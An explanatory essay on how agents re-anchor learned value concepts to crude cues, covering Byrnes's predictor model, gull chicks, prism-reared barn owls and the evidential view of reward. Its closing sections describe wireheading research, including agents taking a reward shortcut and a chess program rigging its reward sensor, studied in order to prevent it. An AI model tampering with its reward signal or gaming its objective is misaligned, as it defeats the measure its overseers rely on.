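# Circularity in re-anchoring learned value concepts to ground-truth cues

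## Value concepts, cues and the need to re-anchor

An agent that learns what matters to it, whether a person, an animal or a machine, has to keep that learning accurate. It can do so by occasionally checking what it has learned against simple signals that it treats as reliable, such as pain or a gentle touch. But these signals can mislead, so the agent must judge which ones to believe, and it makes that judgement partly with the same learning it is trying to check. This problem has no settled name and hardly any literature of its own. A few discussions of how innate drives connect to learned ideas come close to addressing it, but most relevant work comes from research on animal behaviour, the philosophy of emotion, epistemology and machine learning.

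A child learning to judge whether a caregiver is well disposed to her is learning a *value concept*, an abstract category that an agent's motivation depends on. She relaxes around him when she thinks the concept applies and keeps her distance when she doesn't. The part of her mind that reports how strongly the concept applies, either to the scene in front of her or to a thought about the future, is a *concept detector*. *Cues* are simple signals, innate in an animal or designed into a machine, that the agent treats as ground truth for a value concept. The child's cues are mainly warm touch and tone of voice. A *reading* is the value of a cue on one occasion, such as a hug or a sharp word. When her detector disagrees with the readings, she *re-anchors* it by adjusting it until they agree again.

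*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) addresses why a person would need cues at all. Byrnes divides the brain into a part whose circuits the genome specifies (the hypothalamus and brainstem) and a part that learns its contents from scratch (the cortex, among other regions). The genome can build a reaction to feeling disliked, but it cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent an acquaintance called Rita, or politics, or the insult implied in something Rita says about politics, because a brain forms all those ideas within one lifetime. Byrnes calls linking such ideas to the right reactions a symbol grounding problem. Learning could find the link, but only with a signal that indicates when the link is right. The argument depends on the assumption of learning from scratch, and Byrnes grants that a critic could reject that assumption instead of accepting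 the conclusion.

Another of Byrnes's sketches shows how motivation might come to depend on a learned detector. In this sketch, circuits in a small child's brainstem detect a nearby adult by sight, sound and smell, and trigger fear by default. If the learned detectors predict safety and affection, the brainstem follows that prediction and does not trigger fear. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and does not insist that human brains work this way. If they do, a child whose detector is wrong about an adult will be calm with someone she should avoid, or afraid of someone who would look after her.

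### What a crude cue gets wrong

The child still needs the concept, even though the cues are the standard for it, because a simple signal tracks only a simple thing. The warm-touch signal responds to heat, pressure and movement on the skin, which often go with affection and often don't. A lovely voice can belong to a salesman who feels no affection for the child. And a caregiver who is away for a week provides no cues, though he may be thinking of the child the whole time.

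In gull chicks, a cue can trigger a response without the thing it stands for, and an exaggerated fake can trigger it more strongly than the real cue. A herring gull carries food home in its craw, the chick pecks at a red spot on the parent's bill, and the pecking makes the parent bring the food up. A natural history page, *The herring gull*, notes that a stick with a red spot painted on it will also set the chick pecking. In experiments that Tinbergen and Perdeck published in 1950, a model with an extremely long, thin bill drew more responses than a normal one, as Hailman recounts in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, investigated the same effect in a related species, whose chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at their own parent's bill.

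Animal behaviour researchers call such an object a supernormal stimulus. It does more damage than an ordinary fake because an agent that follows only the cue will leave the real thing for it. For the child, the equivalent would be a person or machine with a softer voice and a warmer touch than any tired parent can sustain.

Nobody is sure why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that it matches the angle from which a crouching hatchling first sees the bill, but Ross-Smith found little support for that. She found some evidence that the rod resembles food, since chicks also chose food items that were red, thin or striped, but she could not rule out that the response is a useless by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. More relevant to the child, she also found that naive chicks peck at a wide range of objects and quickly become more selective with experience, which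 may help them learn what their own parents look like.

### How a concept can be talked round

A learned concept can be a much better guide than touch and tone to whether an adult is well disposed to a child, because it can draw on everything she knows. She may know that he is short with everybody before breakfast and that he drove two hours through snow to fetch her, neither of which she could learn from his touch or tone.

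The same breadth lets argument sway the concept. Suppose he is indifferent to her. She has good reason to wish that he cared, and some of the thousands of things she knows will fit the belief that he is strict because he cares. This kind of reasoning is called *rationalization*. The reasoner reaches a conclusion because she wants it and then finds grounds for it, and with practice this can become a habit.

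In the discussion under Byrnes's later essay *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), a reader raised the worry that if the thought that a friend is happy feels good, people might simply think it all day, whatever the facts. Byrnes replied that they mostly can't, because what a person can think at a given moment depends on sensory input and on everything the person has learned. Someone at a desk in Boston cannot in general think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar, and someone who knows that Sally is unhappy cannot just think that she is happy. On his account, the brain builds its picture of the world by predicting what comes next, and it does not adopt a belief for being pleasant. He allows that people do try to get around this indirectly, by persuading themselves that their friends are happy, and that they sometimes succeed. They can also avoid an unpleasant thought by thinking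 about something else.

Byrnes keeps some of his reasons for this view private, so outsiders cannot fully check it, but everyday cases fit it. The child cannot look at a man who is shouting at her and think he is being gentle, but she can dwell on the birthday he remembered and avoid thinking about the visits he missed. After some months of this, her detector may indicate affection with high confidence.

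### Encapsulation as a protection

This sort of persuasion cannot affect a process that cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. Majeed's *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?* describes a system as *informationally encapsulated* if information stored in other systems, above all beliefs and desires, does not affect how it works. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea central to his account of perception. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

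Fear can work in a similar way. Majeed borrows a case from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan in which you are afraid of Fido, the neighbours' dog, although you judge him to be harmless. If the process that produces your fear of dogs takes no input from your judgement, the fear will persist however firm that judgement is.

Encapsulation is a nuisance for Fido's neighbour, but it could protect the child, because a reading can test a belief only if the belief has not already altered it. If the feel of a touch is encapsulated, a cold hand on her shoulder will still give a low reading, even if she has convinced herself that her caregiver secretly loves her.

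This protection has two limits, both of which follow from Majeed's analysis. First, encapsulation shuts out what an agent already knows or believes, but it doesn't limit incoming information. The same property therefore makes an encapsulated cue hard to change by argument and easy to fool. To tell the painted stick from a parent, a chick would have to use knowledge about sticks and parents when it pecks, and a process open to that knowledge would also be open to bad arguments. Second, Majeed accepts that training may allow beliefs to penetrate emotional processing, and gives the example of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that can reduce a person's fear of dimly lit streets. An argument that fails to change a cue at first may therefore change it if repeated over a long period.

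Philosophers also disagree about whether emotions are encapsulated. Majeed argues that they sometimes are. According to the neuroscience Majeed relies on, fear has one route that bypasses the cortex and runs without influence from belief, and another that passes through the cortex and takes in background knowledge. In *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, Pendoley attacks a common argument for likening emotions to sensations, which is based on the fact that some emotions, such as a fear of flying, persist despite the belief that there is nothing to fear. She argues that emotions usually do change when beliefs change, which makes them more like thoughts than sensations. She also argues that beliefs can be stubborn, drawing on psychological research into how discredited information continues to influence people. She adds that researchers have not settled how far even perception is encapsulated,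 and that some of them think encapsulation comes in degrees.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Majeed needs only some emotional processing to be encapsulated some of the time, and Pendoley's argument leaves that possible. Her argument does undercut the use of Fido as proof. A fear that persists despite better knowledge might come from an encapsulated process or from a second belief, that dogs bite, which has failed to update. The case for encapsulation then has to rest on the separate evidence about routes in the brain.

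For the child, this makes some cues safer than others. Heat and pressure on the skin are close to raw sensation, and her opinions probably have little effect on them. Tone of voice is less safe, because loudness is acoustic but whether a remark is teasing or contemptuous depends on what she thinks the speaker means. "I feel loved when he is here" would make a poor cue because, if Pendoley is right, that feeling will usually depend on what she already believes about him.

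### Why a detector does not stay right

This would matter less if the child could set her detector correctly once and never update it again. Byrnes describes such a detector in a sketch of imprinting, in which a newly hatched goose fixes on something to follow. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple image processor in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like, using criteria so loose that boots and boxes can qualify. Whatever it detects becomes the training signal for a "mommy" detector, which permanently stops updating when the window ends. Byrnes says that this account is speculative and that he knows little about geese.

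One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that a detector which has stopped learning will get worse, because loved ones change. A parent who bonds with a newborn has to keep recognising the child as it grows up and looks nothing like a newborn. Another reader answered that mother geese barely change in appearance, so a gosling may never need an update. Both can be right, because the need for updates depends on how fast the object changes and how long the detector has to last. A child has to read a caregiver's affection for fifteen years or more. In that time the signs of affection may change, from lullabies to lifts home from parties, or the affection may cool while the signs continue. A detector fixed when the child is two will misread the caregiver in either case. However, a detector that never stops learning can also go wrong. The second reader remarked that puppies and baby rabbits easily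 fool the "my kid" detector in humans if a person spends enough time with them.

The other source of error is inside the agent. A detector responds to the world only through the agent's learned representations, the internal patterns that stand for things, and these can shift as the agent learns more. Suppose the child's detector gives heavy weight to a pattern that, when she is three, stands for "he is pleased with me". As she learns finer distinctions between moods, the pattern comes to stand for "he is amused". The detector and the caregiver have not changed, but the detector now signals goodwill when he is laughing at her.

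Nobody has measured how often this happens to value concepts. The reader who raised the problem thought it was especially serious for an AI system that learns and improves quickly. Byrnes accepts the possibility but doubts that it affects adult brains much. In the 2024 discussion, he points out that adults can recall and understand decades-old memories, which suggests that the brain's pointers to meanings stay basically stable after early childhood. On that evidence, the need to re-anchor is greatest for very young children and for machines that keep retraining.

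A detector that updates on its own output, without any cue, may not stay accurate. Byrnes considers a rule under which a gosling that is more than 95 per cent confident that it sees its mother updates towards being 100 per cent confident. The rule might follow the real mother through every change in how the gosling represents her, or it might gradually go wrong until the detector fires at patterns in noise. Byrnes does not know which would happen, and he attributes the difficulty to the lack of an independent ground truth. The detector's own output cannot distinguish *drift*, the growth of error in a detector over time, from successful tracking, because each update is consistent with that output in both cases.

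So the child has to go back to touch and tone, but she cannot trust every reading. His hand may be warm because he has been holding a cup of tea. He may shout at her because she has run into the road, in which case the harsh tone is real but is not evidence against his goodwill. Before a reading changes her detector, something has to decide whether it reflects what the cue is meant to track or is faked, faulty or irrelevant. That decision is the *genuineness judgement*. The *gate* is the rule or mechanism that determines which readings reach the detector.

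1. The child's detector for "well disposed to me" picks up errors as her caregiver changes and as her own representations change, so she needs readings of touch and tone to correct it.
2. Some readings mislead, so she has to judge which of them are genuine before she lets them change the detector.
3. To judge them she uses what she knows about the caregiver and the occasion, and that includes her present view of whether he is well disposed to her.
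4. An error in the detector therefore influences which readings she allows to correct it: if she wrongly takes him to be loving, she will tend to put his coldness down to tiredness and accept his warmth as real, and the error survives.

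## How one re-anchoring cycle works

Suppose the child has come to think that her caregiver is very fond of her, and one morning he steers her out of the door with a cold, impatient hand. His touch starts a re-anchoring cycle by triggering the cue, which gives a reading. Her brain compares that reading with her detector's output just before the touch, and the difference is the error. The error changes the detector so that its output will be slightly lower the next time she is with him. When the touch ends, the detector runs without the cue until the next reading, which might come in a minute or in a week.

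The simplest rule for the change is:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (reading − old estimate)

Here *k* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error the detector corrects in one update. For example, if the detector estimates affection at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cold hand gives a reading of 0.2, and *k* is 0.1, then the error is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The detector adds a tenth of that, −0.06, to its estimate, which becomes 0.74.

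A single cold touch changes the detector only a little, but repeated ones add up. Each reading of 0.2 removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after ten of them the detector stands at about 0.41. A larger *k* would lower it faster but would also make it more sensitive to any one reading. If *k* were 1, the detector would copy the latest reading, and one cold touch from a tired caregiver would be enough to change its rating of them from devoted to hostile. If *k* were 0.01, ten cold touches would only bring the detector down to 0.74, the value it reaches after one touch when *k* is 0.1.

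When the readings vary and *k* is small, the estimate settles close to their average, because the upward and downward corrections cancel only there. Suppose that four of his touches in five give a reading of 0.2, and the fifth gives 0.9 because he has been holding a mug of tea. The detector will settle at around 0.34, which is slightly too high. If something blocks the cold readings, the detector will settle at 0.9, even though the arithmetic is correct. The rule has no term for whether a reading is true, so the result depends on which readings reach it.

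The gate can enter the rule as one more factor:

new estimate = old estimate + *g* × *k* × (reading − old estimate)

The detector learns from the reading when the gate is open (*g* = 1) and does not change when it is shut (*g* = 0). An agent could set *g* by asking itself whether it believes the reading, or its wiring could set *g* without that check. In the best-developed proposals about brains, the wiring sets *g*.

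### A detector with a supervisor

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, partly rewritten in May 2026) is the most detailed proposal for how a brain might run such a cycle on social concepts. Its detectors are "short-term predictors", which he explains more fully in *The short-term predictor* (revised 2026). In his example, a person who often hears someone yell "Fore!" on a golf course and gets hit in the face half a second later will start to flinch at the yell.

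The predictor behind the flinch has three connections to the rest of the brain. The context is all the signals available to the predictor. The output is its prediction. The supervisor is a signal that arrives a moment later and shows what the output should have been. For the child, the context is everything she is perceiving and thinking, the output is her detector's estimate of her caregiver's affection, and the supervisor is the reading.

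In Byrnes's toy version of the mechanism, the flinch should come, say, 0.3 seconds before the blow. The circuit tracks which context signals are unusually likely to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does, and connects those signals to the output. Neurons could do this if the connection between a context neuron and an output neuron grew stronger or weaker depending on the activity and timing of both neurons and a supervisor neuron.

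Nothing has to pick out the relevant context in advance, because the circuit ignores signals that don't help it predict. A predictor can therefore learn to respond to an idea that the genome could not have anticipated. A hardwired circuit could make a newborn flinch at any blob that grows quickly in its field of view, but it could not make someone flinch because they know they are playing golf or that a particular room has a low ceiling.

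The supervisor also gives the detector more information than a reward would. After a bad outcome, a learner has to find out by trial and error what was wrong. When the supervisor's reading is 0.2 and the detector's estimate is 0.8, the difference shows which way to move the estimate and how far. The detector therefore learns quickly, but it learns just as quickly from a false reading as from a true one.

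On Byrnes's account, the innate circuits that supply the readings are crude. A circuit that evolved because of venomous spiders will fire at centipedes and miss an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still. Byrnes has also argued that such a circuit should have no adjustable parts, since nothing could supply the signal for adjusting them. Each cycle therefore adjusts the detector towards the cue and leaves the cue unchanged.

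Between readings, the brainstem uses the detector's output without checking it. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and uses it to explain why people react to the thought of a friend's opinion when they are alone. In this mode the detector's output serves as its own training signal, so the error is zero and the detector doesn't change, even if it is wrong.

### Why learning has to stop at times

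Byrnes needs a gate because the brain can learn the wrong thing even from an accurate reading. For example, when someone is absorbed in a novel whose hero is in a rage, their idea of intense rage is active, but their body may be only mildly annoyed or calm. If their brain learned from that mismatch, it would learn that rage is a mild state.

The details depend on *interoception*, the sense of how one's own body is doing. Byrnes counts pain, temperature and gentle touch as interoception, so the child's warm-touch cue is interoceptive. A person learns many ideas about feelings, such as rage, nerves and excitement. One of Byrnes's predictors learns which of these ideas go with physiological arousal, the body's state of alertness, from their correlations with actual arousal. He compares this predictor to a linear probe, a simple model that AI researchers train to find where a larger network represents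 something.

The correlations hold only while the person is attending to their own body. Suppose the predictor has learned that rage goes with an arousal of 0.9, and the novel reader's body is at 0.2. With *k* at 0.05, thirty such scenes would lower the predictor's estimate for rage to 0.35. Byrnes solves this by setting the learning rate to zero unless attention is on actual bodily input. The predictor keeps producing output while the person reads, but it does not learn.

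In this scheme, reflexes largely control where attention goes. When a spider skitters at the edge of someone's vision, their eyes, head and attention turn towards it, which forces them to think about what is there. An itchy bite likewise draws their attention to their body. Seeing or hearing another person triggers what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*, which draws attention towards that person and, for a fraction of a second, away from one's own bodily state.

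While the learning rate is zero, ideas about feelings can change to fit the other person. If Zoe walks in looking stressed, the idea of stress becomes active even though the observer feels fine. The predictor learned from the observer's own arousal, but it now signals how aroused Zoe seems to be. If the learning rate were not zero, the predictor would gradually learn that this kind of stress does not come with arousal in the observer, and it would stop responding to Zoe.

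Byrnes uses signals of this kind to build a circuit that makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. The circuit fires most when the friend makes eye contact or starts talking to you. The friend is probably thinking about you at those moments, so the circuit makes you want to be liked. This desire is close to the child's concept of a caregiver who is well disposed to her.

If he is right, re-anchoring leaves a large part of her concept unchecked. Readings from her own body keep her idea of pleasure attached to real pleasure. But she infers whether her caregiver is pleased from his face and from what she knows about him, and no reading in this circuit tests that inference. She can correct it only by ordinary means, such as expecting him to smile and seeing that he doesn't.

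Most of this is hypothesis. It is standard neuroscience that animals have innate reactions to simple sights and sounds and learn to anticipate them. Byrnes himself proposes that one part of the brain learns from scratch while another supervises it, and that attention switches a predictor's learning on and off. He is very sure of the innate heuristics and the predictors, fairly confident about attention, and calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best.

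He infers the gate from the circuit's design, which would fail without it, and not from a measurement. He lists several ways a brain could implement the gate. The brainstem might set the error signal to zero, a separate chemical signal such as acetylcholine might switch learning off, or ideas detached from the senses might be too faint to drive learning. He does not know which is right.

### The spider on the exercise bike

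One critic told Byrnes that his gating was not selective enough. When a spider appears in a dark corner, many things are active in a person's mind, including the corner, the friend next to them and perhaps the fabric of their shirt. If the fright opens the gate, why doesn't the person become afraid of all these things?

Byrnes first answered that fewer things are active than the critic supposed. Attention shifts about ten times a second, and the fright pulls it to the spider, so the person is mostly thinking about the spider when the learning happens. The critic then offered a harder case, in which you are alone in a basement and a spider lands on an old exercise bike. You must be paying some attention to the bike because the spider is on it, but you are very unlikely to become afraid of exercise bikes.

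Byrnes conceded that his first reply failed here, and accepted the consequence. He thinks you do learn something about the bike, but that it is too weak to notice. A version of the update rule shows how this could work. A real detector does not store one number for each situation. It adds up contributions from many active ideas, each with its own weight, and after an error each weight changes in proportion to how active its idea was:

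change in weight = *k* × error × activity of the idea

Say the fright produces an error of 1, *k* is 0.1, the spider is active at 1 and the bike at 0.1. The spider's weight rises by 0.1 and the bike's by 0.01. A different bike in a well-lit gym would then produce about a hundredth of full alarm. The same bike in the same basement would produce more, because the basement and the lighting have also gained small weights, which add to the bike's. Byrnes expects that spiders jumping out of five bikes in five different places would make the fear of bikes noticeable. Meeting many bikes without spiders should gradually remove it, a process psychologists call extinction.

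The reply is plausible, and it fits the way people become wary of one particular cellar. But it relies on repetition, rather than the gate, to sort out what is relevant. The gate lets in the fright along with everything that happens to accompany it, and the accidental features lose their influence later because they differ from one occasion to the next. An accidental feature that is present every time will keep its influence. If a child's caregiver visits her only in hospital, where she also gets her injections, the pain is real, it grabs her attention, and he is there every time she feels it. With any wiring that opens the gate for pain, her detector will learn to treat him as bad.

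### Cannell's proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, has proposed a similar mechanism that he calls "correlation guided proxy matching". He regards imprinting in young birds as one case of it. The bird has an innate detector for "mother" that is too simple to work well in the long run. It only has to work well enough during the normal early period to identify which learned pattern correlates with it. The learned pattern then takes over from the detector.

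Cannell saw that copying a crude detector might also copy its mistakes. He imagined training a cat detector on images labelled by a poor detector, with cats in 20 per cent of the images. If there were 1,000 images, and the poor detector flagged 160 of the 200 cat images and 80 of the others, a third of its "cat" labels would be wrong. Cannell suggests having the learner favour images that the poor detector flags and that also resemble the learner's training images. Such a learner could later reject a stuffed animal that the original detector would have mistaken for a cat, because a stuffed animal is unlike anything in the training images.

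The remedy depends on what the training period contained. Boots are familiar to a gosling that hatches among them, so a remedy that favours resemblance to past experience will favour boots. Cannell grants that his mechanism is only reasonably reliable, and only when the early environment is sufficiently normal. In other environments, he expects it to fail in the ways imprinting does.

Cannell also differs from Byrnes about what happens to the cue afterwards. In his scheme, once the brain has found the learned pattern, it should use only that pattern, because it ought to be better than the crude detector in every way. This protects the agent from later fakes. For example, a salesman's tone of voice could not win over a child whose detector no longer responded to tone. But abandoning the cue also ends re-anchoring permanently, so any mistake from the early period remains. Byrnes's gosling has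 the same weakness, but his predictors for bodily feelings keep receiving readings for life.

Both proposals need a simple cue that reliably accompanies the concept, and for some concepts it is hard to think of one. A sceptic about such proxies pointed out that imprinting works on things an animal can directly see or hear, and could not imagine what simple signal would pick out "someone is cheating me". Byrnes raised the corresponding problem for machines with Cannell. For an AI system to learn a concept such as human flourishing from a proxy, someone has to write code that computes the proxy. Byrnes asked whether anyone could write that code today and then walk around town checking its output. Without such a signal, the update rule has no input.

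### Owls that learned to hear in the wrong place

The gate in Byrnes's account opens based on where attention is, regardless of whether a reading is genuine. Like an encapsulated cue, it is therefore unaffected by argument but unable to detect a fake reading.

Experiments on young barn owls show the drawback of this. They are among the clearest demonstrations that one signal in a brain can calibrate another, although they concern how owls locate sounds rather than anything like affection, and they do not test Byrnes's gate.

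An owl locates a sound using differences between its ears, such as the sound reaching the nearer ear slightly earlier. What a given difference means depends on the size and shape of the owl's head, so a growing owl has to keep learning it, using vision as the standard. When researchers raised owls with one ear plugged and then removed the plug, the birds misjudged the direction of sounds. Young owls corrected these errors within a few weeks, but only if they could see.

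The loop is useful when vision is right. In *Vision calibrates sound localization in developing barn owls*, Knudsen and Knudsen (1989) tested what happens when it is wrong. They fitted twelve owls with prisms over both eyes on the day the birds' eyes first opened and left them on for up to seven months. The prisms shifted everything the owls saw to the right by 11, 23 or 34 degrees, but did not significantly alter what reached their ears. Knudsen and Knudsen then measured where the owls turned their heads in response to sights and to sounds.

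The owls learned to misjudge where sounds came from. Those with 11- or 23-degree prisms turned to the right of a sound by about as much as the prisms had shifted their vision, and those with 34-degree prisms turned by about half the shift, or 17 degrees. The owls never learned to correct their vision. They turned to the right of whatever they were looking at while they wore the prisms, and straight towards it as soon as the prisms came off. Knudsen and Knudsen concluded that owls use vision to calibrate their hearing whether or not the visual information is accurate.

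The update rule correctly predicts the result for the two weaker prisms. If every reading equals the true direction plus 23 degrees and none is rejected, the estimate settles at that value. For the strongest prisms, the rule predicts a shift of 34 degrees, but the actual shift was smaller. Knudsen and Knudsen take this to mean that vision can move hearing by only about 20 degrees. Such a limit caps the damage from a badly wrong cue. The owls do not seem to have rejected the cue, because an owl that had rejected it would have kept its hearing where it was.

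Sight gave the owls no warning of their errors because the prisms turned with their heads. An owl that turned 23 degrees too far to the right saw its target in the middle of its view, where a successful turn should put it. The owl's hearing was correct but conflicted with its sight, and its brain resolved the conflict by changing its hearing.

Recordings from the owl's optic tectum, a midbrain region that holds maps of both visual and auditory space, show the same one-way correction in single neurons. After eight weeks of prisms, these neurons respond best to a different time lag between the ears. Their visual responses, measured with the prisms off, do not shift. *The plastic ear and perceptual relearning in auditory spatial perception* describes a similar result in ferrets. Researchers cut an eye muscle in newborn animals, which displaced their visual map, and the auditory map shifted to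 match.

The same review points out that vision is not essential for learning to locate sounds. People born blind locate single sounds as well as sighted people, and sometimes better. A visual standard shifted by prisms therefore seems worse than none. The comparison is loose, because the owls with plugged ears did badly without vision, and people may differ from owls.

### A gate that closes with age

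Owls have a second protection, also fixed wiring, because prisms have most of their effect on young owls. Knudsen and Knudsen (1990), in *Sensitive and critical periods for visual calibration of sound localization*, fitted prisms to 19 owls aged 10 to 272 days to study how the capacity to adjust changes with age. Brainard and Knudsen (1998), in *Sensitive Periods for Visual Calibration of the Auditory Space Map*, looked for the same changes in the optic tectum. In adults raised normally, prisms barely change the tuning of the neurons, though the same prisms would change it greatly in a juvenile.

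An age limit protects a mature owl from false cues, even if nothing identifies them as false. *Brain Development, V*, an article in a psychiatry journal, reports that, despite this limit, prism-reared owls can recover normal sound localization at whatever age the prisms come off. The article suggests that this is because the pathways for normal hearing are largely in place at birth, so the owl can return to using them.

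If that explanation is correct, it is not encouraging for value concepts. On Byrnes's account, a child's idea of being cared for has no prepared pathway to return to, because she builds it from scratch. A childhood of misleading cues could leave her with a mistaken idea and no correct one to fall back on.

### Choosing what a reading is about

Even when a cue is trustworthy, the learner has to work out what to apply it to. A brain that uses vision to calibrate hearing, for example, has to match each sound with one of the many things in view, often without knowing exactly where the sound came from. *Looking at the Ventriloquist* calls it puzzling how people manage this, and considers some simple rules that might be enough. One rule uses timing, so that if a ball meets a bat at the moment of a crack, the brain could assume that the crack came from there. Judging by its title, the study favours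 another rule, in which the brain learns from what the eyes find after they have moved.

A timing rule doesn't test whether a match is correct. Ventriloquists exploit this by moving the dummy's mouth in time with their own voice, so the audience hears the voice coming from the dummy. The effect can also last. After people have spent some time with sights and sounds that are consistently offset in space, they continue to misplace sounds when there is nothing to see. As in the exercise bike example, the match comes from a coincidence, but here somebody has arranged the coincidence and can repeat it at will.

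When volunteers wear prisms, their hearing usually shifts less than their vision does, but the shift can be larger if the experimenter tells them to attend to what they see. This gives some support to Byrnes's idea that attention controls how much a brain learns from a reading. It also suggests that a gate based on attention is less isolated from the rest of the mind than it first appears, because a person can influence it by deciding what to attend to.

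The child can therefore get around the wiring without any argument about her caregiver's touch. She can think about something else while his hand is cold and savour the moments when it is warm. Pain would override this because it forces her to pay attention, but a slightly impatient touch may not. The gate would work as designed, and her detector would still receive readings biased toward warmth.

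Better wiring of the same sort could not have helped the owls, because nothing in the light entering their eyes showed that it had passed through a prism. To discount that light, an owl would have needed to know something about prisms or give weight to what it heard.

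## Judging whether a reading is genuine

A person wearing the owls' prisms could learn to discount what they saw, because people can understand what prisms do. To use that knowledge, an agent has to treat a reading as an event with several possible causes. A cold touch might come from indifference, hands chilled by a frozen steering wheel, or numb skin. The more likely the child thinks it is that the man touching her has just been driving, the less the touch should change her detector.

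Researchers have developed this idea mostly for reward, the signal of pleasure or success that drives learning in animals and some machines. On the *evidential view of reward*, reward signals are evidence about what an agent values rather than the things it values. Much of the argument also applies to the child, because a hug is rewarding to her as well as informative.

### Two jobs for one signal

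In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal a program learns from, by trial and error, and the quantity it learns to maximize. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that these two roles are separate in natural agents.

He starts from the puzzle that an innate reward signal has to be simple, like the taste of sugar or the pain of a burn, yet people also want to prove theorems and see their children flourish. If the innate signal is the goal, then science and love are only ways of getting more of it, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that delivers it. If the goal is whatever a person has come to want, we still have to explain how they learned to want it, and learning needs a target before it can start.

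De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind tries to estimate and pursue a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that innate signals are evidence about it. He compares this to judging an object's distance by sight. Light on the retina informs the estimate, but the estimate is about the object, not the light. Other evidence can also change the estimate of basic value. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, even though they have received no new reward.

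This changes what an agent gains by cheating. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines *wireheading* as manipulating how reward is measured instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. An agent whose goal is the signal itself has good reason to wirehead, and limiting the signal may not stop it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with a common algorithm received a capped signal, like the limited relief a meal gives from hunger. In both tasks, they got this relief through a shortcut and left the task unsolved, though solving it was the better strategy. They returned to the task when the shortcut carried a modest penalty.

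An agent that treats reward as evidence would gain nothing from manufacturing it, because it would only mislead itself about its own target. De Font-Reaulx compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know where it comes from.

He also says that such an agent will learn the truth provided that its model of the situation is sound and the signal is not systematically misleading. Random errors cancel out in the long run, but errors in a consistent direction do not, which was also the problem for the owls with prisms. His example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. It will not converge on the right values however many meals it eats.

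The child can't tell from a biased signal that it is biased, so she is back to judging touch partly by her present opinion of her caregiver. De Font-Reaulx's condition specifies what a genuineness judgement has to achieve, but not how to make one.

Byrnes doubts that the evidential view describes people. In an exchange with paul_dfr, a commenter who favours the view, he said that people's feelings about their innate drives fit neither it nor its rival. The commenter could not name a well-known learning algorithm that treats reward purely as evidence, but thought some existing ones could be adapted.

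### An agent that may not choose its own evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave a formal version of the view ten years earlier, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an agent that would learn its goal from reward without any incentive to tamper with the reward. Their running example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A sufficiently clever program would discover that it could alter its sensor to report 1 forever.

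In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state of the world, *s*. A judge applies a utility function *u*, which the agent does not know, and gives an inner reward, *u*(*s*). The agent sees only the observed reward, *r*, which is the inner reward after it passes through a sensor. A working sensor passes it on unchanged, while a rigged one might turn every reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe reward *r* in state *s*, allowing for any tampering. *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the judge's true utility function. Together with the state, *C* implies a probability *C*(*r* | *s*) for what a sound sensor would show. When a reward arrives, the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

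*C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*) × *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*)

Here *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) is 1 if *u* assigns exactly that reward to the state, and 0 otherwise.

Updating in this way does not prevent cheating. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess program that assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The program can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only the less likely utility function allows a loss together with a reward of 1, so the program will become certain that losing was the goal. Judged by that utility function, this plan scores 1 and the neutral position scores 0.

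The program has done through its actions what a rationalizing person does in thought. It has picked the conclusion that is easiest to satisfy and arranged the evidence to support it. Everitt and Hutter block this with a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every reward,

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

The reward the program expects to see must match the reward it would expect from a sound sensor. The losing plan fails this test because the program is certain it will see 1 but believes a sound sensor would have only a one-third chance of showing 1.

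Under the constraint, the agent's average belief after the reward, weighted by how likely it thinks each reward is, equals its belief beforehand:

sum over *r* of *B*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*)

The one-line proof substitutes Bayes' rule into the left-hand side, where *B*(*r* | *s*) cancels with *C*(*r* | *s*), leaving *C*(*u*) multiplied by probabilities that add up to 1. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. As Everitt and Hutter put it, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Since the agent can't expect any permitted action to shift its beliefs about the goal, it judges actions by its current beliefs. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

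They also tested the idea in a toy world with twenty states and ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward no matter what happened. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with a sound sensor.

The constraint helps the child less, because it limits what an agent does before a reading, not what it believes afterwards. After a permitted action, the agent trusts whatever reward it sees. Everitt and Hutter justify this by assuming that a sensor stays sound unless the agent deliberately interferes with it, though they acknowledge that somebody else might interfere. A child whose caregiver has been holding a hot mug gets a misleading reading even though she hasn't tampered with anything.

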